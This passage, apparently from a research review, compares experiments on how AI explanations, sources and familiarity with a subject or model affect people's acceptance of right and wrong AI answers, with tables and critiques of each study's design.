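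All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only 200 judgements, and the results section contains no significance tests. If every judgement were independent, the 6.6-point gap in accuracy between the best groups and the decision-only group would have a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 16 points. The 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations is even less certain because it is based on 100 judgements per group. The clearest difference is in acceptance of right answers, which was 15 points higher for people with traces than for the decision-only group, with an interval of roughly 2 to 27. But with this many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance.

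### Which explanations seemed helpful

After answering each question, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. This order is odd, because the traces were the only text that R1 produced while working out its answer. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had finished, so they couldn't describe how R1 worked.

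People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. They judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%). The paper's percentages imply that about 55% of answers were right when people found the trace helpful, and about 44% when they didn't. A trace that seemed unhelpful was therefore only weak evidence that the answer was wrong, but people treated it as strong evidence.

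### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgements for each level of familiarity, with false trust in brackets.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
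| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

Every explanation made people's judgements more accurate than the decision alone when they were unsure or couldn't solve the problem, but none did when they said they knew the answer. This resembles the result for easy mazes in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

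Participants who couldn't solve a problem still did better with an explanation, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that people need to know a subject well to judge a model's reasons. But they had studied these subjects at school and may have known enough to notice a doubtful step.

Two-sided explanations worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. People who couldn't solve it had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust when they saw the full trace. The introduction's claim that two-sided explanations are best for people who aren't confident of solving a problem is therefore true only of the first group.

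The figures for people who knew the answer probably rest on very few cases. For example, 8 correct judgements out of 13 would give 61.5%. Unlike the others, these people also wrote down their own answer before they saw the model's. The problems people recognise are also likely to be easier, so differences across a row may reflect difficulty as well as familiarity.

### Persuasive reasons for uncertain predictions

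In a larger experiment, Marusich and colleagues tested written explanations on decisions that nobody could verify from the information given. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a set income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case and was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After six practice cases, each person judged 20 more and saw the true outcome after each one.

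The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy (p = 0.44), nor did they change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. They did affect how often people followed the model, but only the neutral explanations raised this rate significantly above that of the prediction-only group. The persuasive explanations had a weaker effect, and reliance seemed to fall back again with the extremely persuasive ones. The researchers had expected more persuasive text to make people rely on the model more and judge less accurately, but neither happened.

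People relied more on both right and wrong predictions. Much of the increase came from wrong predictions, which would explain why people's results didn't improve even though they followed a fairly accurate model more often. This analysis was exploratory, as was a comparison of how many people beat the model. About 30% did so with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% for the two persuasive styles, but the difference wasn't significant.

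People took much longer to respond after an extremely persuasive explanation, even though the timer started only once all of the text was on the screen. Perhaps the exaggerated language made them suspicious. These explanations contained both manipulative phrases and strong arguments, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Newer models had appeared by the time the data were complete. Marusich and colleagues gave some of them the same prompts and compared the text. They don't expect newer explanations to change the results much, but they haven't tested this on people.

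### Factual questions with and without sources

Kim and colleagues used factual questions, whose answers people could look up. They described a fictional AI system called Theta to 308 people and showed them its answers to eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Participants saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and never learned which answers were wrong.

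| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Average accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Discrimination (d′), from these averages | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Without sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

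Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper doesn't report a significant difference between the two increases. As in the exam experiment, there is no sign that the explanations made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. People wrote one 65.3% of the time when Theta gave only a wrong answer, but 27.6% of the time when it added an explanation. Explanations might therefore do more harm in ordinary use, where people could ask their questions and read the replies, than they did in this experiment.

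### Longer explanations and confidence

People can become more confident in an answer just because its explanation is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Each person saw 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be correct. The answers were to multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science and law, and most participants knew too little to answer them on their own.

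The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. On the bell-curve scale, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for people and 1.0 for the models. The internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

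A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and the certainty expressed in them. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with only a statement of the model's certainty. But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations (0.54) than with only the statement of certainty (0.57).

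### Reasoning with a planted flaw

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning, whereas all the experiments above had people judge whether an answer was right. They used 400 everyday scenes, each with a picture, a short description and a human label of the behaviour as morally acceptable or unacceptable. A model wrote sound step-by-step reasoning about each scene. The researchers then left some of the reasoning intact and changed the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

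Each of 800 online workers saw one scene with the reasoning and a verdict that either matched or contradicted the human label. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error (verdict matches label) | Trust (verdict matches label) | Reported an error (verdict contradicts label) | Trust (verdict contradicts label) |
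|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

People's trust in the system depended more on its verdict than on its reasoning. They trusted it more when its verdict matched the label but its reasoning was contradictory (3.10) than when its reasoning was sound but its verdict didn't match the label (1.97). Across all participants, trust correlated positively with agreement (0.82) and negatively with reporting an error (−0.45).

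Those two correlations aren't quite comparable. People rated agreement and trust one after the other on seven-point scales, while the question about errors allowed only yes or no. It is also reasonable to distrust a system whose moral judgement seems badly wrong, even if its reasoning is tidy. Noticing a flaw did matter, since people who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 for sound reasoning.

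When the verdict contradicted the label, people seem to have become more willing to report errors but no better at finding them. They reported more errors, including far more in sound reasoning, and their d′ for telling contradictory reasoning from sound reasoning was slightly lower (about 1.5, against 1.9 when the verdict matched the label). These values are rough because the 4% in the table probably stands for only a handful of people.

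Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, perhaps because readers fill in a step that seems obvious. They were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A confident tone made people report errors less often (40.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording), but it hardly changed agreement or trust. These averages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

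### Law questions where written explanations helped

The clearest success is in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where a language model's explanations helped people with LSAT questions both when the model's prediction was right and when it was wrong.

| | Followed right predictions | Answered correctly despite a wrong prediction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
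| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These percentages imply that the model was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its prediction would have done better by always copying it, while people who saw the language model's explanations did clearly better than the model.

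The result differs from that of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where arguments written by one of the researchers did not improve accuracy on law questions. Who writes the explanation may matter, since expert explanations also helped less than the language model's in the newer experiment. The type of question may matter too, because a law question contains everything needed to test an argument, while people can't work out someone's income from a census record. But explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles in the newer study, so its success with law questions may not extend to other tasks that people could in principle solve.

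### Comparing the remedies

Several of these experiments also tested ways to make people accept fewer wrong answers. The table shows how acceptance changed, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Compared with | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | Answer only | +7.3 | −7.3 |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | Answer only | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Sources added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Explanation only | +1.7 | −5.9 |
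| Visible contradiction (Kim and colleagues) | Consistent explanation | Not tested | −13.6 |

The evidence is strongest for sources. The experiment on sources was much larger than the one on two-sided explanations, and sources had significantly different effects on people's agreement with right and wrong answers. However, the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages. Invented or irrelevant links might reassure people without helping them.

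Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links, so even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer in most cases. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway.

When people saw an explanation beside the sources, they accepted more right answers than with sources alone, but also more wrong ones. Based on the figures in the table of Theta's answers, adding the explanation leads to more correct answers only if the model is right more than about 57% of the time.

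In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people often used evidence from outside the model to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for how well a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that raising the score requires adding outside information suited to the subject.

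Two-sided explanations need no outside information, but the case against an answer may be weak. On one exam problem, R1 computed an integral correctly. The reasons against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as a wrong sign in one step, without identifying one that R1 had made. Unless readers can check the sign themselves, they learn from this list only that the answer, like any other, might be wrong.

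A contradiction in an explanation can warn people that the answer is wrong. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues hadn't planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. They suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but they haven't tested this.

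Another option is to make the wording match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the explanation had expressed doubt when the model's confidence was low and certainty when it was high. In those cases, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

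## Experiments on familiarity with the subject matter

People need to know something about a subject to correct a model's answer, and that knowledge may also help them notice that the answer is wrong. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, a 2022 experiment by Ford and Keane, tests this by comparing how the same people do on a subject they know and one they don't. Comparing experts with beginners would be a poor test, because the two groups also differ in age, training and confidence.

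### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Ford and Keane recruited 96 native English speakers online to judge a neural network's labels for two sets of handwritten numerals, one Arabic (the digits used in English) and one Kannada. Each set had 12 right labels and 9 wrong ones. Participants saw every label beside the three nearest neighbours that the twin system had found. They rated from 1 to 5 how correct the label was and how helpful the neighbours were, and after each set they answered questions about their trust in the system.

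Familiarity matters here because handwriting varies. Someone who grew up with Arabic numerals knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2, while a closed loop at the top makes it an 8. Someone new to Kannada can compare a numeral with a printed version, but doesn't know how far its shape can vary before it becomes a different numeral. This kind of knowledge seems quite specific. Ford and Keane cite an experiment by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at matching fingerprints, but behaved like novices when matching upside-down faces.

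Before each set, participants saw an average image of every numeral with its name, so they had some familiarity with Kannada. The researchers also chose numerals that resembled their average images about equally in both sets, so that neither set would have messier handwriting.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| **Right labels** | | |
| Judged correctly | nearly 100% | 90% |
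| Rating of correctness | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Rating of the neighbours' helpfulness | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Seconds per label | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| **Wrong labels** | | |
| Judged correctly | 77% | 43% |
| Rating of correctness | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Rating of the neighbours' helpfulness | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per label | 15.4 | 15.4 |

People did worse on both kinds of label when the numerals were unfamiliar, but the difference was far greater for wrong labels. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, measured by d′, works out to roughly 3.4 for Arabic numerals and 1.1 for Kannada. The Arabic value is imprecise because people called right Arabic labels wrong only four times in over a thousand ratings. There is no sign that unfamiliarity made people readier to accept labels in general, since c, which is lower when people accept labels more readily, is about −1.0 for Arabic numerals and −0.7 for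 Kannada.

Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as judging the label correct and a rating of 1 or 2 as judging it wrong, and they left neutral ratings of 3 out of the percentages. If 96 people each rated 12 correct labels in each set, there should be 1,152 ratings of correct labels per set, but the percentages use 1,144 for Arabic numerals and 1,097 for Kannada. That suggests 8 neutral ratings for Arabic numerals and 55 for Kannada.

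Neutral ratings were probably more common for wrong Kannada labels, whose average rating of 3.15 is close to the middle of the scale. If a fifth of those ratings were neutral, for example, people rejected only 34% of the wrong labels and accepted 46%. A neutral rating isn't the same as an accepted error, because a reviewer at work who is unsure may ask a colleague.

The response times also suggest hesitation. People spent about two seconds longer on wrong Kannada labels than on right ones, and as long as they spent on wrong Arabic labels, although the paper concludes that they quickly mistook wrong Kannada labels for right ones. They may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. The times cover both ratings, so people may also have spent the extra seconds deciding whether the neighbours had helped.

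People rated the neighbours most helpful when they could already read the numerals and the labels were right. Ford and Keane suggest that people call an explanation helpful when the task feels easy. Yet people still rated the neighbours 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness when Kannada numerals were wrongly labelled, although most of the firm judgements of those labels were mistaken.

Trust did not differ significantly between the two sets, even though people noticed far fewer errors in one of them. In the earlier digit studies, people began to trust the system less once more than about 4% of its labels were wrong. Here 43% were wrong in both sets, which may already have made trust so low that missing some of the errors made little difference.

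### What the numeral experiment leaves open

Every participant saw neighbours with every label, so the experiment can't show whether neighbours help people judge unfamiliar numerals. The paper still claims that the examples helped people with right Kannada labels but not with wrong ones. Testing either claim would require a group that saw only the labels. The 90% result for right labels could be due entirely to the average images that participants saw beforehand.

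The neighbours might even have done harm, because a person who can't read the numeral has little else to judge by. Ford and Keane's later Kannada experiment doesn't settle this either, because it also had no group without explanations.

The high share of errors in the experiment also makes the results hard to apply to ordinary use. The network was right about 96% of the time on both kinds of numeral. If a reviewer checked 100 ordinary Kannada labels and rejected them at the rates in the table, she would reject about 10 of the 96 right labels and 2 of the 4 wrong ones, so most of her rejections would be mistaken. With Arabic numerals, she would reject about three labels, nearly all of them wrong. People might behave differently if only one label in 25 were wrong, but a reviewer who didn't know the numerals would probably still reject many right labels.

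A stronger test would add participants who read Kannada. If they did as well on Kannada numerals as English speakers did on Arabic ones, familiarity would be the likely cause of the difference. Some of the difference may instead come from the script itself, since some pairs of Kannada numerals look very alike.

### Checking claims with evidence at hand

A fact-checking experiment seems to contradict the numeral results. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to review a language model's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Co-author Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists the paper among those its chapters reproduce and reports the same participants, claims and agreement rates, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence.

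For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw nothing else from the model. A second group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw a written explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Everyone could open two documents that the model had used as evidence. They then chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research.

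In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false. People read the documents and paid little attention to the model, so the researchers changed the question and limited them to five minutes per claim.

| | Verdict and certainty only | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
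| Discrimination (d′), from these averages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the model's verdict, and discrimination was almost identical in the three groups. About 64% of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Kim and colleagues had found much less interest in sources that people had to reach through a link, perhaps because a document on the same screen takes less effort to read.

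After the task, participants said how much they had known about each claim beforehand. They had known nothing in 58% of cases. In 25% they had seen something similar, and in 14% they had seen the claim but weren't sure whether it was true. They were confident that they had known the answer in only 2.5% of cases (about 40 of more than 1,600 answers).

People who knew something about a claim drew on their own knowledge more often. Prior knowledge also seemed to affect how useful they found the explanations. When people knew nothing about a claim, they rated the explanation of the verdict at 5.24 out of 7, compared with 4.60 for the verdict and certainty alone. When they knew something, the ratings were 5.04 and 4.83, a difference that was not significant. These results don't quite establish that knowledge changed how useful people found the explanation, because the researchers did not report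 a test of whether the two differences in ratings differed from each other.

People agreed with the model's verdict about as often when they knew something about the claim (about 53% of cases) as when they knew nothing (about 56%). If every answer were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −8 to 2 percentage points.

### How knowledge can matter without changing overall agreement

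The familiarity results combine right and wrong verdicts, which hides the effect that the numeral experiment found. Knowledge could make people use more of the right verdicts and fewer of the wrong ones, but when half of the verdicts are wrong, these changes cancel out in the total.

The table gives two invented patterns. Both agree closely with the published totals, if people knew something about right and wrong verdicts equally often.

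| | Knew something | Knew nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge improves checking** | | |
| Used right verdicts | 78% | 70% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 28% | 42% |
| Used all verdicts | 53% | 56% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| **Knowledge makes no difference to checking** | | |
| Used right verdicts | 72% | 74.5% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 34% | 37% |
| Used all verdicts | 53% | 56% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

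In the first pattern, people who knew something about a claim were almost twice as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but in the second they were no better. The published agreement figures are consistent with both patterns, so they aren't evidence against the numeral experiment. Separate rates for right and wrong verdicts would show which pattern occurred, and the researchers could calculate them from the answers they already have.

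Even the large effect in the numeral experiment looks smaller when right and wrong labels are counted together. People's acceptance of wrong labels differed by 34 points between familiar and unfamiliar numerals. If half of the labels had been right, people would have accepted about 61% of the labels for familiar numerals and 73.5% of those for unfamiliar ones, a gap of 12 points.

Other differences could make the effect of knowledge in the fact-checking study small as well as hard to detect. Adults who read Arabic numerals have seen them every day for decades, whereas participants who "knew something" about a claim might only have heard a similar one once. The researchers had also replaced claims that seemed too familiar in early trials. Finally, participants reported their prior knowledge after reading the documents, when people can easily feel they knew something all along.

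The documents may also have made prior knowledge unnecessary. The model labelled the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" true, with 73% certainty. One document said that most brands use plastic but not all, so anyone who read it could reject the verdict without knowing anything about tea bags. The model also rejected a claim that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded parts of Northern Ireland, though one document said the claim was fair. Few participants can have known much about Northern Irish woodland, but they could judge the claim from that document.

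Nothing on the screen in the numeral experiment showed which answer was correct in this way. Prior knowledge probably matters less when the material contains the answer, as Fok's argument about verification also implies.

According to the thesis, people used the model's verdict less often when they said that the evidence had informed their decision (50% of cases) than when it had not (64%). This comparison also combines right and wrong verdicts. People chose whether to use the evidence, so those who used it may already have doubted the verdict.

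### Giving beginners an expert's knowledge

Researchers can give knowledge to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who didn't receive it. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), by Dikmen and Burns, did this in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend money to strangers through a website. Non-expert participants invested with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some of them also had access to information that experienced decision-makers had identified as relevant. According to Ford and Keane, this information explained why a given factor affects the decision.

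This study comes close to testing directly whether people need to know which features should matter before they can judge a model's reasons. Participants with the extra information relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and trusted it less, but their overall investing performance did not change. Ford and Keane describe the study more favourably, saying that people with the information made fewer risky investments and that adding expertise improves performance but reduces trust. Fewer risky investments don't necessarily mean better returns, so Dikmen and Burns's own conclusion is safer.

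There are at least two possible reasons why better handling of wrong advice did not lead to better results. The assistant may have seldom been wrong on decisions that involved much money, so avoiding its mistakes saved little. Or the information may have made people more sceptical of all its advice, so they lost as much by rejecting good recommendations as they saved by rejecting bad ones. The fall in trust fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is reasonable to trust an assistant less after noticing its mistakes.

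Telling someone why a factor matters can teach them a rule, such as that heavy debts make default more likely, but it doesn't give them the many cases that lenders remember from years of practice and use to see when the rule fails.

### Chess players and job applicants

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) built an AI system that gave chess advice and used an online experiment and a survey to compare people with different levels of chess expertise. People who knew more about chess trusted the system less. The researchers conclude that explanations are vital for experts, but that the focus on explanations may be overrated for people with little expertise.

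The first result and Ford and Keane's summary of the same study can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Ford and Keane report that explanations raised trust among experts but not among non-experts. Strong players may start out more sceptical than beginners and still become less sceptical when they see reasons they can follow. A beginner who reads that a move wins control of the centre may be unable to tell whether that is a good reason.

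An expert who trusts a recommendation more when it is explained may have checked the reasons, or may just have recognised the vocabulary. Expertise can even be a handicap, as in the study by Morrison and colleagues, where well-fitting examples misled birdwatching experts.

*When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports another chess experiment, in which advisers gave answers without explanations. Players at tournaments evaluated positions from past games, then could revise their evaluations after seeing the answers of a stronger or weaker adviser. Weaker players had more to learn from good advice, but it didn't bring them closer to stronger players, largely because the weaker players lost more whenever they ignored a good adviser.

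Beginners may have the most to gain from a model's advice but be the least able to recognise that it is better than their own answer. Explanations could help them recognise it, but Bayer and colleagues' conclusion suggests that explanations help beginners less than they help experts. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, explanations did help people who couldn't solve a problem, but those people may fall between Bayer and colleagues' beginners and experts.

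Working in a field doesn't guarantee that explanations will protect a person from bad advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on choosing job applicants, with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Explanations did not offset the harm done by incorrect advice. Inexperience alone is unlikely to explain this, because some participants do such work. But unlike someone reading a digit, even an experienced recruiter may have no quick way to show that a recommendation is wrong.

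*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for experts. Domain experts, including factory workers, who saw a heat map with the model's prediction performed better than those who saw only the prediction. The study had no group of novices, so it doesn't show whether the heat maps helped because the participants were experts.

### Better checking or more faith in one's own view

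Knowing the subject could help people tell a model's correct decisions from its wrong ones, or it could just make them stick to their own opinions and accept fewer of both. The numeral experiment clearly fits the first description. The lending experiment could fit either, depending on whether people who knew the subject also accepted less of the model's correct advice.

Trust is a poor guide to which of the two occurred, and the fact-checking study adds little on this point. Warren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.43 between how much people trusted the model and how often they agreed with it across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups had almost the same average trust, so these figures can't all be right.

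The distinction is also less clear than it seems, because people can check a model well by relying on their own view if that view is good. On a task with two possible answers, a person who is right 90% of the time alone might ignore the model's reasons and accept its decision only when it matches her own answer. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, she accepts 90% of its right decisions and 10% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Someone who does the same but is right only 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5.

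The first person looks like a far better checker, but both people have checked only their own answers. The model's help doesn't make either of them more accurate, because each always ends up with the answer they would have given alone. People probably did mostly the same with the Arabic numerals, since they could read the digit themselves.

This matters when an organisation chooses who will check a model's decisions. An expert who answers independently can catch many of the model's errors, but the organisation then pays for all of the expert's work and gets little from the model or its explanations. People hope that explanations will let them check decisions when their own answer is uncertain or wrong.

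The numeral task would suit a test of whether knowledge helps people use explanations. Researchers could teach a randomly chosen half of the participants to read Kannada numerals, and show neighbours to half of each group. If the neighbours improved discrimination only among people who had learned the numerals, knowledge would be helping them use the explanation. If training improved discrimination by the same amount with and without neighbours, the benefit would come just from being able to read the numerals.

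## Experiments on growing familiarity with the model

A reviewer who can't judge a case herself may still know the model well enough to doubt its decision. She may have noticed that it often gets blurred images wrong, or that it was wrong twice this morning. At least four things happen as people get to know a model. They form a first impression from the earliest decisions they see, and they learn roughly how often the model is wrong. They may also learn which kinds of case it tends to get wrong. And once the work becomes routine, they may stop looking closely. Each of these should affect people's acceptance of right and wrong decisions differently.

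| | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good first impression | Accept more | Accept more | No change |
| Bad first impression | Accept fewer | Accept fewer | No change |
| Learning that the model is usually right | Accept more | Accept more | No change |
| Learning where the model fails | Accept as many or more | Accept fewer | Rises |
| No longer looking closely | Accept more | Accept more | Falls |

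A rise in over-reliance could therefore mean that people have formed a good impression of the model, learned that it deserves their trust, or become careless. To tell which, researchers need to know whether people also accepted more of the model's correct decisions and whether the order of the cases mattered.

Becoming familiar with a model makes someone better at checking it only if they learn where it fails. Suppose a model labels 100 animal photographs, 70 taken by day and 30 at night, and gets 65 of the daytime photographs right but only 15 of the night ones. A reviewer who knows only that the model is right 80% of the time has no reason to check one photograph rather than another. If she knows the model is less accurate on night photographs, she can accept every daytime label and label the other 30 photographs herself. If she labels 90% of photographs correctly, day or night, she ends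 up with 65 + 27 = 92 correct labels, compared with 80 if she accepts everything and 90 if she labels all 100 herself.

### First impressions of an insect classifier

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied first impressions in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. Their 111 participants reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and spiders, each with a label and a heat map. The system was simulated, with 19 right labels and 21 wrong ones. An entomologist on the team made the heat maps by marking the parts she would use to identify the animal. About half of the participants had studied entomology for at least a year, and most of the others were computing students. Some saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five labels, all participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

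The order affected only the experts' average trust. Experts who saw the wrong labels first trusted the system less than any other group, while novices trusted it and overestimated its accuracy in either order. Of the 28 experts who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust had fallen as the errors appeared. Of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only eight said their trust had risen, although the last 19 labels were all correct. One expert in this group noticed the improvement but by then found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

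The trust averages exaggerate the effect of first impressions, because the two groups had seen different evidence when they gave most of their ratings. Averaged over the eight ratings, the share of labels so far that were right was about 80% for people who saw the right labels first and 17% for people who saw the wrong ones first. So even someone whose trust exactly followed the system's record would have reported much higher trust on average if they saw the right labels first.

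Participants' final estimates are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experts who had started with right labels still gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy than experts who had started with wrong ones. However, on a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055) and did not differ significantly between experts and novices.

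Novices may have been unaffected because they couldn't recognize the errors. If every label looks plausible, the order makes no difference. Novices would also be unable to learn how often the system was wrong, let alone where it failed. People seem to need some knowledge of the subject to get to know a model just by watching it, unless someone gives them the right answers.

Nourani and colleagues report trust and estimated accuracy, not how readily people accepted right and wrong labels.

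### Starting with a model's strengths or its weaknesses

A second experiment from the same group, reported in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), measured how well people did the task. 110 students used a search tool to check whether kitchen staff in 30 cooking videos followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool used a real model that recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others poorly, such as pineapples. Some students began with four rules that drew on the model's strengths, and the others with four that exposed its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which included the video segments the model had used and its confidence in what it had detected.

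Students who saw the model's weaknesses first made significantly fewer mistakes overall, but they also underestimated how well the model recognised the things it was good at. This would be expected if a bad first impression makes people rely less on the model, whether it is right or wrong. The paper's count of mistakes can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes, and they didn't remove the effect of order.

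Tiredness could also explain the difference. Students who began with the model's strengths reached the difficult rules last, when they may have been tired or no longer checking the videos, while the other group saw those rules first. To isolate the effect of first impressions, an experiment would have to vary only the first few cases and then give everyone the same later cases in the same order.

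The kitchen experiment also tested whether people had learned where the model failed. After about 20 minutes with the tool, the students predicted whether it would match particular video frames to a search. They were right 59.9% of the time if they had seen explanations and 60.1% if they hadn't, not much better than guessing. But those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions.

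### A larger test with blurred faces

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, found much smaller order effects in two experiments with 713 people. They tested whether first impressions worsen the feedback people give when correcting a model's explanations. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box around the place where a fictitious model had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it elsewhere.

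In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

The researchers measured agreement by how much the person's final box overlapped with the model's. The average overlap was 80% when the model's box was right and 18% when it was wrong. Perfect corrections would still have left an average overlap of 12.5% for the wrong boxes, because half of them already covered a quarter of the correct area. The 18% therefore doesn't mean that people accepted nearly a fifth of the errors.

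Seeing more errors early made people slightly less likely to follow later ones, but only in photographs where the face was hard to find. In those photographs, the overlap with wrong boxes was 19% for people whose model improved and 24% for the other two groups. The three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically (3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 out of 7).

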